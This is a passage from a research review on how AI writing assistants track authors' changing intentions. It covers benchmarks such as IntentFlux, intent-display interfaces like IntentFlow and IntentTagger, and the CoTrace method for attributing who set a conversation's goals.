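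Evidence about an author loses value as it ages. *WASP* (2026) reports tests on collections of reviews and abstracts in which people's most recent texts were the best guide to their writing. The oldest texts kept about half of the recent texts' advantage over another person's texts in one collection, and less than a tenth in the other. Some of this drop may reflect a change of subject rather than taste.

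Several newer systems record how a user's preferences change. *TransMem* (2026) stores each update as a transition from one preference to another, and had the best overall scores on two tests of personal memory. In an example from *VitaBench 2.0* (2026), a memory that kept rewriting its summary of a user crossed out her old tastes for spicy food and pork, and worked better for her than one that searched past records. But models still act on outdated preferences. On a test of tracking such changes in *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), the best system, GPT-5.5 with a written memory, used the outdated preference 25.7% of the time.

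A preference can also change before the author edits anything. *HorizonBench* (2026) tests whether models can infer a new preference from an event in the user's life. For instance, if the author mentioned that her uncle had died, a model might reasonably guess that she now wants a gentler portrait of him. It should check with her before rewriting the essay, because she might want the opposite.

Longer studies are needed to show whether any of this helps writers over time. *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* and *TreeWriter*, both from 2026, show that such studies are feasible, though neither focused on learning from edits. The first studied unprompted suggestions and followed 16 people for a week as they used customisable assistants. The second studied document planning and included two months of real use by people writing long documents together. Fang and colleagues name long-term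 studies of how writing preferences evolve as future work. A useful test would be whether the preferences a model infers from an author's edits in the first week still predict what that author changes in the fourth.

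## Following a user who changes their mind: the IntentFlux benchmark

A system that learns from edits may need several essays to notice that an author's taste has changed. An author can also announce a change of mind in the middle of one essay. Suppose she asks for a piece about what she learned from being fired, and several drafts later types, "Actually, this is about my uncle's shame." Her first instruction is now a superseded requirement, meaning one she has replaced or withdrawn. But it is still in the conversation, along with the drafts written to satisfy it, and both can influence the next reply. The model might write a new opening about her uncle but keep the old paragraph on her own resilience.

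Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, call this failure intent drift. Their benchmark, IntentFlux, compares models' performance when a user keeps changing a task with their performance when the user states the final version outright. Part of the difference comes from getting the task in pieces, because models also do worse when a user reveals a task bit by bit without changing it.

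### When a task arrives in pieces

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) splits problems with known answers across several messages. In one problem, Jay can build 20 snowballs an hour but two melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long it will take until he has 60. In the split version, a simulated user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, then supplies the facts one message at a time.

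The researchers ran over 200,000 conversations with 15 models on six kinds of task, including code, arithmetic and summaries. When the user gave the task in pieces over several messages, scores were 39% lower on average than when the user gave it all at once. Models kept 95% of their original score when they received the same pieces as a list in one message, so the rewording did not cause the drop.

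Each model attempted each task ten times, so the researchers could separate ability from consistency. A model's score in its better runs (the 90th percentile) fell by only 16%, but the gap between its better and worse runs more than doubled. Models tended to give a complete answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions, and then keep relying on that answer after the user supplied the missing facts.

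This weakens the case for drafting first instead of asking a question, which leaves no faulty draft in the conversation. REVOIR's calculation counts the author's effort in correcting a draft, but a rejected draft also stays in the conversation and may make the next one more like it.

The models in that study are now old. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team repeated the test on newer models and found an average loss of 33%. On Python tasks, some models lost only 10–20%.

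### Revealed, revised and switched goals

In those conversations, the user never took anything back. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) added two further kinds of change. Besides revealing that she is vegan, a user looking for a restaurant might change the location from New York to Brooklyn, or switch from finding a restaurant to booking a table.

The researchers built each conversation backwards from a problem with a known answer. The last message completes the original problem, so that answer still applies. Earlier messages contain wrong values that the user later corrects or related tasks that the user later abandons.

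GPT 5.5 solved 99% of school maths problems when it received them in one message, but 80.5% when the user revealed two details late, revised two and switched tasks twice. Two revisions alone left accuracy at 97%, while two switches alone lowered it to 87.5%. Extra messages alone did not lower accuracy. GPT 5.1 scored 87% in four-message conversations with one change of each kind, and 87.5% when the researchers repeated messages to make seven. It scored 82% when the seven messages included two changes of each kind.

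An author who changes her word limit from 900 to 700 has revised one value. Changing the essay's focus from her own lesson to her uncle's shame is probably closer to a switch than a revision, because the model has to reconsider what each scene is for, even though the restaurant and the firing remain.

### How IntentFlux adds and removes requirements

IntentFlux represents what the user wants as a set of requirements, G, which the user can change in three ways:

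Add(g): G becomes G ∪ {g}

Delete(g): G becomes G \ {g}

Replace(g, g′): G becomes (G \ {g}) ∪ {g′}

Here ∪ puts a requirement into the set and \ takes one out. The essay might start with

G₀ = {she is fired from her uncle's restaurant; the essay is about what she learned}

and change as follows:

1. Add(at most 900 words)
2. Add(end by stating the lesson)
3. Replace(the essay is about what she learned, the essay is about her uncle's shame)
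4. Delete(end by stating the lesson)

The final set is

G* = {she is fired from her uncle's restaurant; the essay is about her uncle's shame; at most 900 words}

Zhang and colleagues plant two kinds of superseded requirements. A variant is a plausible value that the user later replaces, like "what she learned" in the essay, and a decoy is a plausible constraint that the user later withdraws, like the stated lesson. As in the work by Tack and colleagues, each conversation ends at a task that already has a grader, such as a set of tests for a program or the correct number for a maths problem. Zhang and colleagues keep a decoy only if obeying it would change the grader's result.

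The stated lesson would fail that test, because an essay that ends with a moral still meets all three requirements in G*, and a grader working from the list would accept it. A request for a 1,000-word kitchen scene would pass it, because obeying the request would break the word limit. Deleting a requirement from a set does not forbid anything. When the author says "forget about stating the lesson", she may mean that she no longer insists on one or that she wants the essay to end without one, and the notation records only the first meaning.

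### Results for eight models

The main test has 125 tasks in code, arithmetic, database queries, tool calls, table descriptions and summaries. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, plays the user and ends each conversation by asking for the final answer without repeating the requirements. The plan allows up to one variant per requirement under light revision, three under medium and five under heavy, with the same limits on the total number of decoys. In an earlier trial with more tasks, conversations averaged 13 turns under light revision and 37 under heavy revision.

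The table shows the share of tasks on which each model earned full marks.

| Model | Told directly | Light revision | Medium revision | Heavy revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.592 | 0.344 | 0.240 | 0.184 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.584 | 0.368 | 0.376 | 0.200 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.632 | 0.384 | 0.320 | 0.264 |
| GLM 5.2 | 0.576 | 0.368 | 0.304 | 0.232 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.608 | 0.376 | 0.264 | 0.224 |
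| HY3 | 0.592 | 0.328 | 0.304 | 0.200 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 0.640 | 0.448 | 0.312 | 0.192 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.592 | 0.288 | 0.240 | 0.232 |

Every model did significantly worse at every level of revision than when told directly. The scores in the first column are low partly because 42 of the tasks ask for a summary or a description of a table, and anything short of a perfect score on these counts as a failure. Gemini 3.5 Flash never got a perfect score on any of them, even when told directly. If the same is true of Claude Opus 4.7, its drop from 0.592 to 0.184 means it solved 89% of the other 83 tasks at first and 28% after. The table would also then contain almost no evidence about prose.

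A separate experiment with Qwen3.5-122B, scored with partial credit, tested whether the length of the conversation, rather than the revisions, lowered scores. The model averaged 0.778 when it received the task in a single message. It averaged 0.734 when the user stated all the final requirements at the start and then sent messages confirming that nothing had changed. With revisions over the same number of turns, it averaged 0.469. On table descriptions, the model scored 0.50, 0.50 and 0.22, in the same order. In arithmetic, however, it scored the same in both long versions, so length could account for the whole loss.

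This control rules out length as the general explanation but does not isolate the effect of changes of mind. It supplies every requirement in the first message, while the conversations with revisions also reveal requirements gradually. The difference of 0.265 therefore includes the effect Laban and colleagues had already found. When Zhang and colleagues read the conversations, they saw that models often correctly left deleted requirements out of the answer. In tool calls, a common mistake was to put a new value in the wrong place.

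### Rejected ideas

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) separate these effects in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*. They took 414 tasks in code, maths, database queries and tool calls, and wrote several versions of each. In one example, a user who is buying four bags of a product suggests two instead, then accepts the change in one version and rejects it in another. The table shows the average accuracy of eight models.

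| Version of the task | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Everything in one message | 91.7 |
| Spread over several messages | 55.4 |
| Spread out, with two messages that clarify a requirement | 51.0 |
| Spread out, with a change the user suggests and accepts | 49.9 |
| Spread out, with a change the user suggests and rejects | 47.4 |

Most of the loss comes from spreading out the task. An accepted change lowers accuracy by only 1.1 percentage points more than a harmless clarification does, while a rejected change lowers it by 3.6 points more. The researchers also examined cases that a model solved without the suggestion but failed with it. In these cases, the rejected value appeared in 60% of the wrong answers after a rejection, and the old value appeared in 31% of the wrong answers after an accepted change.

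Two of the newer models responded differently. Averaged over the four kinds of task, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 61.5% when the task was spread over several messages, 62.5% with an accepted change and 58.6% with a rejected one. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 63.5%, 60.1% and 54.3% in the same three conditions. Both scored at least 93% when the whole task was in one message, so they still had much more trouble with scattered information than with a single change of mind.

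Rejected ideas matter for writing because authors often think aloud. The essay's author might type, "What if he apologises at the end? No, he never would." The plan for the essay hasn't changed, but the next draft could still include an apology. The risk seems to grow as rejected ideas accumulate. In a longer test with four models, four rejected suggestions lowered accuracy by 20.8 points, while four rounds of clarification lowered it by 8.1.

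### StateForge and the list of active requirements

Zhang and colleagues designed a fix called StateForge, which keeps a list of the requirements that are still in force. After each user message, a language model acting as a tracker updates the list and removes any conclusion that depended on a requirement the user has dropped. StateForge places the list just before the user's latest message, so that the answering model reads it after the earlier conversation. A separate check can make the answering model try again if its answer breaks a formatting rule.

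An ordinary summary is most likely to fail at removing dependent conclusions. Suppose the model planned to end the essay with the author running her own kitchen, because the essay was about what she had learned. After the subject changes to her uncle's shame, a summary might still list that ending as settled. StateForge should remove it but keep the restaurant and the word limit.

The researchers tested the repair on Qwen3.5-122B under medium revision, again giving partial credit. The unrepaired model scored lower than in the length experiment, so scores can be compared only within each experiment.

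| Method | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Whole conversation, no help | 0.367 |
| Rolling summary (Deep Agents) | 0.354 |
| Compressed history (OpenHarness) | 0.392 |
| StateForge | 0.467 |
| Whole conversation plus the true final list | 0.549 |
| Final task in one message | 0.778 |

StateForge's gain of 0.100 is unlikely to be chance, but the list itself may not be the cause, because StateForge also makes extra calls to a language model. In a later run, the researchers gave the same number of calls and the same token budget to a method that only recapped the conversation. The recap scored 0.441 and StateForge 0.428, too close to separate with 125 tasks.

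Giving the model the true list recovered less than half of the loss. The rest can't come from mistakes about what the user wanted, because the list gave the model that information. But the model also had the whole conversation, including old requirements and its own earlier attempts. It scored 0.229 higher when it received the same final task in a single message without that history, so the history is probably the obstacle.

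Other studies have found a similar gap. Laban and colleagues had the user restate everything at the end of a task split across messages, which raised GPT-4o's score from 59 to 77, compared with 93 when the original task came in a single message. Tack and colleagues restated the user's current aim at every turn. After task switches, this raised GPT 5.5's accuracy on database questions from 65% to 75%, still short of its 80% when the task came in one message.

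To get around this problem, the model could list what it thinks the author wants, let her correct the list, and write the next draft in a new conversation that contains only the list and the passages she wants to keep. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) gives some support for this in question answering with retrieved documents, where merging the conversation into one request fully recovered the loss for some retrieval methods. Discarding old messages is a bad substitute. *TRIAD* (2026), a test of search over several messages, found that keeping only the last message gave worse results than keeping them all in each of 22 comparisons, because earlier conditions often still applied.

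In some settings, a model can recover from a user's changes of mind if the user restates the final request. Zhang and colleagues also tested 100 simulated errands, such as arranging deliveries, in which the model used tools during the conversation. The partial-credit score was 0.697 without changes of mind and 0.594 with them, but 0.720 when the user restated the final request before finishing. The model completed 19% of errands perfectly in all three conditions.

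Training is another option. Chen and colleagues trained small models on full conversations to match the predictions of a copy that saw only the final task, which raised average accuracy from 40% to 51%. Zhang and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model to update requirements in its reasoning. Its score rose from 0.296 to 0.461 on tasks that changed, but fell from 0.745 to 0.718 on tasks stated directly.

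### Traces of the old version in finished prose

Most of these tasks have one right answer, so a superseded requirement either makes the answer wrong or has no visible effect. A prose draft, however, can follow the new instruction and still show signs of the old one. *AFVE-Bench* (Chu, 2026) tests this on professional documents in English and Chinese, including hiring evaluations and clinical summaries. In one example, a user asks for a guide to one login method, then for a guide to a different one instead. The model writes the new guide correctly but begins it with "Unlike the earlier persistent-login approach".

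Human annotators judged the drafts of 11 model configurations without knowing which model had written each one. Of 2,388 drafts that fully adopted the new approach, 19.8% still revealed the old one, and nine in ten of these did so by drawing a contrast. The share that revealed the old approach was 23.9% for Claude Sonnet 5, 11.5% for GPT-5 and 5.3% for Llama 4 Maverick. When one draft showed the old approach, the next revision still showed it about two-thirds of the time.

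In the essay, the equivalent would be an opening such as "This is not a story about what I learned." A reader who hadn't seen the earlier drafts would wonder why the author was denying it.

However, the change of mind does not seem to cause this. Chu included conversations in which the user never asked for the old approach and the opening message only mentioned it as an option. The rate in those conversations was 19.3%, compared with 20.5% after one request for the old approach and 19.0% after two. Models apparently contrast the new version with any alternative in the conversation. This fits the finding about rejected ideas and suggests that an author should be careful about mentioning what she does not want.

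### Simulated changes of mind

IntentFlux contains far more reversals than people made in the short writing sessions of the DiscoverLLM study. The heavy condition is better understood as a stress test than as a forecast of how often essays will go wrong. The light condition is more relevant, and it still lowered every model's share of fully correct answers by at least 0.19, though that figure, too, includes the effect of revealing the task gradually.

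IntentFlux also assumes that the latest instruction determines the right response. *TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests cases in which it should not. In one, a user starts with a beginner's spreadsheet for tracking stock, gradually adds barcode scanning, links to several shops and demand forecasts, and then asks for a plan to build it all within a couple of months. The model should reply that the project is now too large for that schedule. Nine models passed between 43% and 60% of 490 scenarios, and they were weakest on growing projects like this one and on requests that skipped over an unresolved decision. An author who keeps adding scenes to a 900-word essay presents the same problem, because each request is reasonable on its own.

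The simulated users in IntentFlux also state every change in words. Zhang and colleagues checked 100 of the users' messages and found that 96% expressed the planned change faithfully. A real author may never say that her essay is now about her uncle. She may just cut sentences about herself and ask for more about him, and the model would have to infer that her first request no longer holds. A tracker that updates only when she explicitly adds, deletes or replaces a requirement could keep the old one on its list until the end.

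## Showing the author what the model thinks they want: writing and design interfaces

StateForge keeps its list of requirements for the models' own use. If the list still includes an outdated requirement, such as that the essay be about what the author learned, she finds out only when she reads the next draft, and fixing that draft may leave the list unchanged. Several research tools put the model's interpretation on screen, where the author can read it and change, lock or delete any part. The model can then draft immediately, without asking first, and show the guesses behind the draft. The author needs to respond only to the wrong ones.

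*Conversations in Space* (Amin, Adatepe and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with eight experienced users of language models, whose complaints explain the appeal of this approach. Six disliked having to choose between accepting a reply as it was and regenerating all of it. One asked for a fix to the third paragraph and received a completely different version. Another wrote long prompts listing every paragraph the model should leave alone, and a third was afraid to request changes to a nearly finished text in case the model ruined it. Seven of the eight edited by hand instead of asking for a revision.

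### How IntentFlow displays a request

Ram and colleagues found that few research systems let people work on their intent directly. Kim, Son and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion from 46 papers in *IntentFlow*. Only five papers described a way to return to earlier intents to edit or reuse them, and six showed how an intent affected the output. The researchers then built a writing tool that does both. Their "intents" are close to requirements, although some are too vague to check.

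Suppose someone asks IntentFlow for a short article on photosynthesis. GPT-4o decides which parts of the interpretation the message affects, and a smaller model fills in a panel with three sections:

1. The goal gives the topic, the field and the type of task, which the researchers expect to stay fairly stable.
2. A list of intents includes items such as "Ensure the article is short and concise". The user can edit or delete them and add others.
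3. A set of controls adjusts matters of degree or emphasis, such as a five-point slider for length. Pointing at a setting brings up a short explanation of its effect.

In IntentFlow, GPT-4o writes the text from all the intents and settings in the panel, and a further step links each one to the passages it affected. Pointing at an item highlights those passages, and pinning it keeps it applied to later drafts. IntentFlow also saves each draft with the panel that produced it, so going back to an old draft restores both.

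If an author asks for "a personal essay about a hard lesson", the panel might include "Describe a professional failure" and "End with what the narrator learned". She typed neither, but IntentFlow also lists intents that it infers are necessary for the task. She could replace the first with an intent about her uncle's restaurant. Pointing at the second would highlight the paragraph on resilience, which might help her work out what she dislikes about the draft.

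This works only if the model recognises the ending as a choice. Kim and colleagues asked 60 people to check the panels for 12 sample prompts, five people per prompt. In 95% of answers, they said the list of intents was reasonably complete, and in 94% they said the links to the text were accurate. But the evaluators had not written the prompts, so they couldn't know what each prompt's writer had left out.

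### Fewer corrections, but as many changes

Kim and colleagues then compared IntentFlow with an ordinary chatbot and document editor running the same model. Twelve people, none of them professional writers, used each tool for 20 minutes. They wrote a social media post explaining a scientific concept with one tool, and an email applying to be a well-known person's secretary with the other. Afterwards, they reviewed their work and labelled each input. The label "correct" meant repeating an intent the system had misunderstood, and "adjust" meant changing an intent's degree or nuance.

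| Average per person | Chat | IntentFlow |
|---|---|---|
| Add an intent | 4.42 | 3.75 |
| Adjust an intent | 1.17 | 4.50 |
| Correct the system | 4.33 | 0.50 |
| Delete an intent | 0.17 | 1.00 |
| All four | 10.09 | 9.75 |
| Return to an earlier draft | 3.42 | 0.92 |

People corrected IntentFlow far less often than chat, but they made about ten inputs in total with either tool. The labelling may explain some of the fall in corrections. The researchers automatically counted any slider movement as an adjustment, whereas someone who had to type "make it shorter" a second time would probably have called it a correction. Adjustments and corrections together came to 5.5 per person with chat and 5.0 with IntentFlow.

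The drop in returns to earlier drafts is stronger evidence, because it doesn't depend on how people labelled their inputs. With chat, people often went back because the model had ignored an earlier instruction or changed too much. One said, "I asked to change only a specific part, but the whole output changed." With IntentFlow, they more often went back after trying different settings and comparing the results.

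Participants gave IntentFlow higher ratings than chat on all 11 questions about expressing their intent, adjusting it and the quality of the draft. Their average workload score was 15.7 with IntentFlow and 19.7 with chat, mainly because they reported less effort and frustration. However, they were rating their own drafts, and the researchers had encouraged them to explore their intents instead of polishing the text, so the study gives little evidence that the panel improves the writing.

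It gives a little more evidence that the panel helps people discover what they want. On 11 occasions across the 12 sessions, someone adjusted one intent and then added another. Kim and colleagues think people sometimes noticed what was missing when they saw how the current intents had shaped the text. The essay's author might lower a slider for "emotional intensity", see that the highlighted passages are all about her, and realise she wants more about her uncle.

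### Tags that users wanted to lock

*Intent Tagging* (Gmeiner, Marquardt and colleagues, 2025) describes IntentTagger, a system in which users control a slide presentation with small tags such as "Audience: New Employees" or "Typography: Sans-Serif". Users can write their own tags, choose alternatives from a menu that previews the slide, or ask for suggestions. Suggested tags have no effect until the user drags them into one of three groups, for narrative, visual style and sources.

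The researchers recruited 12 people through a large software company, all with professional experience of making slides. Each participant made two six-slide presentations for teenagers, one about Marie Curie and one about Nikola Tesla, with ten minutes for each. They used IntentTagger for one and PowerPoint's Copilot chatbot and Designer layout tool for the other.

Participants rated IntentTagger higher than Copilot on all nine questions. On a six-point scale, it scored 2.83 points higher for letting them refine the slides after seeing them, and 2.67 points higher for control. But Copilot kept producing 20 slides, and no participant got a shorter presentation from it. Any tool that produced six slides on request would have had a large advantage, so the ratings are weak evidence about tags in particular.

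Participants then used IntentTagger to make a presentation about a hobby. They finished with an average of 17.5 active tags, about three-quarters of which had started as the system's suggestions, though participants often rewrote them. One person liked that the system "suggests things that I just didn't think about". Such suggestions could help an author who hasn't worked out many of the details, but the resulting list of what she wants can consist largely of ideas she accepted from the model.

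Once participants were happy with a colour or font, they wanted to lock it, because it could change the next time the system generated the slides. "I want to be able to anchor it," one said. IntentFlow's pins would only partly solve this problem, because a pin keeps an instruction in force but still lets the model rewrite the words that satisfied it. To keep the sentence in which she hands back her apron, the essay's author would need to lock the sentence itself.

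Participants were also unsure at first how to word their tags and where to put them. One wrote "Number of Slides: 7" and another "length: 7 slides in total", and participants filed such tags under different groups. The system made seven slides in every case. A few people found the number of suggestions overwhelming, and some wanted to rank their tags, since a colour might matter much less than the audience.

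### Checking a draft against its goals

When the text and the list of goals don't match, either one may be out of date. *From Intention to Text* (Fan, Davis and Viberg, 2026) describes WriteFlow, an academic writing assistant that allows for both. The writer talks through a plan aloud, and the system turns the conversation into goals for the writer to accept or reject. When the writer finishes working on a goal, the system compares it with the outline and the text and points out what is missing. The writer can then revise the text or decide that the goal has changed.

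This could help the essay's author notice a change of mind she has never put into words. If the system reported that the second half contains little about what the narrator learned, the author might realise she prefers that half and change the goal to writing about her uncle's shame.

Fan and colleagues designed WriteFlow after surveying 17 students, who rated setting goals and dealing with changes to them as the most stressful of ten writing challenges. They then tested a prototype with 12 people experienced in human–computer interaction research. A researcher operated the prototype behind the scenes, using replies from GPT-4o, and the study had no comparison tool. Participants first discussed ideas for a critique of TikTok and chose at least three goals. They then looked for mismatches between a revised outline and a paragraph that the researchers had supplied.

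The researchers analysed what participants said during the sessions and in interviews, but did not evaluate their writing. Several said the conversation had helped them clarify vague ideas. One said she might talk "a lot of nonsense at first" but became clearer as she went on. Others said the checks made them more aware of whether their text served its purpose.

But three participants found the long written evaluations tiring, and two of them would have preferred a good example to compare with their own text. Two others worried that a single, complete-looking answer could narrow their thinking. The study also didn't test the most relevant case, in which an author has to decide whether to change a passage they have written to fit an old goal.

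### CoWriter takes the lead

*COWRITER* (Amar, Lieber and colleagues, 2026) presents CoWriter, which gives the model more responsibility for the process. It guides the author through seven steps: defining the goal, brainstorming, outlining, drafting, revising, copyediting and a final review. At each step, it prompts the author to contribute, for instance by asking which of several points appeals to them. The author can depart from this order at any time.

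A log on screen shows the author's stated goal and the steps they have covered. For the final review, a separate model receives the draft and this goal but not the conversation. This might help when the author has replaced earlier requirements, because the reviewing model is not given the discarded instructions. But if the log still contained the old goal, the model would judge the draft against that goal instead of the current one.

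Fourteen graduate students each wrote two blog posts of 750–1,000 words, one with CoWriter and one with a standard assistant. The posts combined research papers with the students' own views and experiences. Both tools ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the same basic interface, but the standard assistant lacked the guided steps, the log, the reviewer and citations to exact passages.

For the same amount of text, CoWriter invited the author to contribute more than twice as often as the standard assistant, and people responded directly to 57% of its invitations, compared with 47% of the standard assistant's. Even so, nine participants found CoWriter less demanding and three found it more demanding. Sessions with CoWriter were slightly shorter, at 62 minutes compared with 68 for the standard assistant. Eleven participants were more willing to publish the CoWriter post under their own name, while one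 preferred the other post. Outside readers also rated the CoWriter posts higher for storytelling and including personal experience.

These results suggest that a model can ask for more input without making the work feel harder, at least if it keeps each exchange short. CoWriter sent more messages than the other assistant, 25 per session against 16, but used 27% fewer words overall. The task also suited this approach, since the researchers had told participants to include personal experiences that no model could supply. The two assistants differed in so many ways that the study can't show how much the displayed goal contributed. Amar and colleagues note that creative writers may want less guidance, as some of the writers who used Fabula did.

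### What a list costs and what it misses

An author has to maintain a list as well as the text, and the list can be long. In *Constella*, a tool by Park, Park and Lim (2026) for developing a story's characters, a writer can enter details such as each character's age and backstory, how the character sees each of the others, and what the character knows about them. A cast of six has 30 of these one-way relationships. Few writers would describe them all, but each one they do describe is something else to update when the story changes.

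Written descriptions also leave things out. Before building Constella, Park and colleagues interviewed 14 writers about how they create characters. One said that two characters may count as close friends even though one missed the other's wedding, and that the relationship gets more complicated the deeper you look. Some writers explored such relationships by imagining scenes that might never appear in the story.

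Constella similarly generates characters' diary entries and their comments on one another's entries. Eleven writers used it for about a week, and the researchers report that it deepened the writers' understanding of the characters' relationships. The essay's author could put "her uncle is ashamed" on a list, but she might have to read a scene to know how openly he should show it.

A list can also make a passing thought look like a decision, for instance by turning "maybe it should be funnier" into "Use humour". None of these studies measured whether people then feel committed to what is on the list. Kim and colleagues recommend keeping tentative ideas available beside settled ones, so the user can compare them before adopting or discarding any. IntentTagger's inactive tags partly do this.

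A pinned item may cause trouble later if the author's intent changes. Suppose she pins "about what I learned" on the first day and discovers a week later that the essay is about her uncle. The pin will keep steering new drafts toward her own lesson until she removes it. She can at least see the pin, unlike a list kept only by the model.

The IntentFlux results showed that a model may not follow even an accurate list. IntentFlow's links help here because the author can look for an item with no corresponding passage.

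### A record of goals across tasks

Each of these tools deals with a single document or presentation. Molinaro and colleagues at Microsoft propose a lasting record from which AI systems could learn why someone is doing a task as well as what they asked for. The record would be a graph linking each goal to the broader goals it serves and the steps that lead to it. It could also store deadlines, relevant files, and the people responsible or affected. Their proposal concerns office work, but a similar record for the essay's author might show that the piece belongs to a planned collection about her family. A model could then avoid repeating a story from another chapter.

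The record would keep a history of changes and distinguish goals the person had stated or approved from those the system had inferred. Molinaro and colleagues want people to review inferred goals because goals concern the future, but the system must infer them mostly from evidence about the past, such as old documents and messages. They cite a 2026 experiment by Chi and others in which people were more likely to act on goals they had set themselves than on AI-written ones, even when the AI's goals were equally relevant and better formulated.

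But asking people to approve every change would burden them, and exploratory work may need goals that stay provisional. The researchers have not tested the proposal. They suggest that a system should update some goals from new evidence and ask about others, but which goals belong in each group is still an open question.

Privacy is a more serious problem. Information about a person's aims is currently scattered across files, messages and conversations, so it is hard to assemble. A single record of those aims could help an assistant understand a request, but it could also help an employer monitor staff or decide what they should pursue. Molinaro and colleagues say each record needs limits on who can see which goals, and that an inferred goal should not automatically have the same standing as one the person has endorsed. They do not explain what would make an employer respect those limits.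 If the author drafted her restaurant essay on a work account, the system might infer that she was worried about being fired, and her manager might be able to read that inference.

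## Measuring who set the goal: CoTrace

A record like the one Molinaro and colleagues propose can show whether an author stated a goal or a system inferred it, but not what led the author to state it. Suppose a model shows the essay's author two endings. She picks the one that stops as she hands back her apron, then asks for the same restraint in the rest of the essay. The request is hers, but she might have asked for something else if the model had shown her different endings. Mallavarapu and Gu cite the psychologist Paul Slovic's argument that people often form preferences on the spot, from the options in front of them. If her preference for restraint formed that way, a model that satisfies it is partly following its own suggestion.

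Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026), in *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, describe CoTrace, a method for measuring how often this happens. It traces each requirement in a conversation log to whoever stated it and to anything earlier that prompted it. Tools that look for AI-written text in a finished piece can't do this. If a model proposes a thesis and a student writes it in her own words, the essay may look entirely hers.

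### One requirement, step by step

One of the conversations in the paper is about a science-fiction film in which aliens make a plane disappear. The user asks how the explosion could absorb heat instead of releasing it, and the model lists six mechanisms, including exotic matter and time manipulation. The user replies, "Use only the ones we can prove with theoretical physics today", and the model cuts the list to three. CoTrace would handle that reply as follows:

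1. A language model splits each message into actions and labels each one as shaping the goal, carrying it out, or neither. The user's reply sets a limit, so it shapes the goal. The model's list answers a question, so it probably counts as carrying out a request.
2. The language model identifies what the conversation is supposed to produce, here an explanation for the film, and lists the requirements for it, such as "uses only mechanisms that current physics supports". CoTrace records that the user created this one, and would also record any later revision or deletion.
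3. A text-similarity filter picks out earlier messages that might have led to the requirement, and the language model scores the actions in them. A direct connection, such as stating or revising the requirement, scores 4 or 5. An indirect one scores 1 to 3. The list has an indirect connection, because without it the user would have had nothing to narrow down. So does the user's opening request for a "realistic" film.
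4. CoTrace adds up the scores for each speaker and role:

contribution of speaker p in role k to requirement r = Σ I(a → r)

where the sum covers the actions a that p performed in role k, and I is the score from step 3.

The paper gives no scores for this conversation, but suppose the user's opening request scores 2, the model's list 3 and the user's reply 5. The user then has 7 points for shaping the goal. The model gets 3 points out of 10, or 30% of the credit, if its list counts as proposing ideas, and no credit if the list counts as carrying out a request.

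This matters for writing because producing a draft is the clearest case of carrying out a request. When a draft changes what the author asks for next, CoTrace would normally attribute that influence to the model's execution rather than to its goal-shaping.

### Results for 638 conversations

The researchers applied CoTrace to 638 English-language conversations with commercial chatbots from ShareChat, a public collection. Writing was the subject of 293 conversations, and the rest were about programming, data analysis or planning. Models accounted for 11–26% of goal-shaping, depending on the kind of task, and for nearly all of the execution. They seldom set the overall aim, but they contributed more to subgoals and most to specific requirements. In academic writing, for example, they contributed about a third of the requirements.

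As conversations went on, users stated more and more requirements that the model had indirectly influenced. Kim and colleagues sorted 30 of these by hand and found that 18 (60%) followed something the model had produced. Eleven of the 18 refined output such as a draft, six built on background the model had supplied, and one followed a plan. With a sample of 30, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 75%. The 60% also includes requirements that reject what the model did. If the essay's author reads the paragraph on resilience and asks for an ending without a moral, the model has influenced her by writing something she didn't want.

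CoTrace misses decisions that nobody puts into words. Under its instructions, a requirement counts only if someone states it or adopts it as binding, and the content of the output itself is excluded. If a model writes an uplifting ending without mentioning it, CoTrace therefore records no requirement from the model, even if the author keeps the ending. This makes the paper's comparison of agents and chatbots hard to interpret. In academic writing, autonomous agents, which can use tools without sending a message first, contributed only 5% of requirements, compared with 33% for chatbots. The researchers conclude that agents take less initiative in shaping goals. When simulated agents had to send a message before each tool call, their share rose from 24.5% to 42.9%, but some of that increase may come from decisions they would otherwise have made silently.

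A vague author leaves the model more to decide. When the researchers told simulated users to be unsure of what they wanted, the assistant's share of requirements rose from 31% to 70%. Across the simulations, the number of requirements did not correlate with the quality of the result.

All these figures depend on model judges, mainly GPT-5.2. One of the researchers checked samples from 37 conversations and accepted 92% of the extracted requirements and 95% of the influence labels, but this check could not find requirements the judge had missed. Six of the nine mistakes in the influence labels credited the wrong party. In some of these, the judge gave the main credit to the user, who had stated only a broad goal, when the model had worked out the specific requirement. The researchers also added random errors to the judge's output, and the main pattern held even when 30% of labels were wrong,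 but random errors would not reproduce a consistent tendency to favour the user. The choice of judge can also affect the results. A small Llama model traced 77% of requirements to something the assistant had written, while GPT-5.2 traced 37%.

### Ten people see their own analysis

The researchers then tested whether seeing CoTrace's analysis changed how people viewed their own contribution. Ten students each worked with a chatbot to plan a day out for visiting parents, and with a human partner to plan another trip. They rated their own and the chatbot's contributions from 1 to 5, before and after seeing CoTrace's analysis of the chatbot conversation.

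| Contribution rated | Average change | Average size of change, in either direction |
|---|---|---|
| Own goal-shaping | +0.2 | 1.0 |
| Chatbot's goal-shaping | −0.4 | 1.6 |
| Own execution | −1.8 | 1.8 |
| Chatbot's execution | +0.5 | 0.5 |

The shift of nearly 2 points that the paper highlights is a fall in people's ratings of their own execution. Their views of who had shaped the goals moved in both directions, and on average they gave the chatbot slightly less credit than before. However, execution and goal-setting overlap. The survey's example of execution was "determining where to go or not to go", which many people would call setting a goal for the trip.

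Nine of the ten said the analysis helped them notice something new. One was surprised by how many decisions the model had made without explicit instructions. Another objected that CoTrace gave no credit for the mental work of choosing among the chatbot's options. The essay's author would settle on an ending by making the same kind of choice. The study had no comparison group, and the researchers acknowledge that seeing the numbers on screen may have swayed people's second ratings. The study also involved travel planning, so it doesn't show how writers would react.

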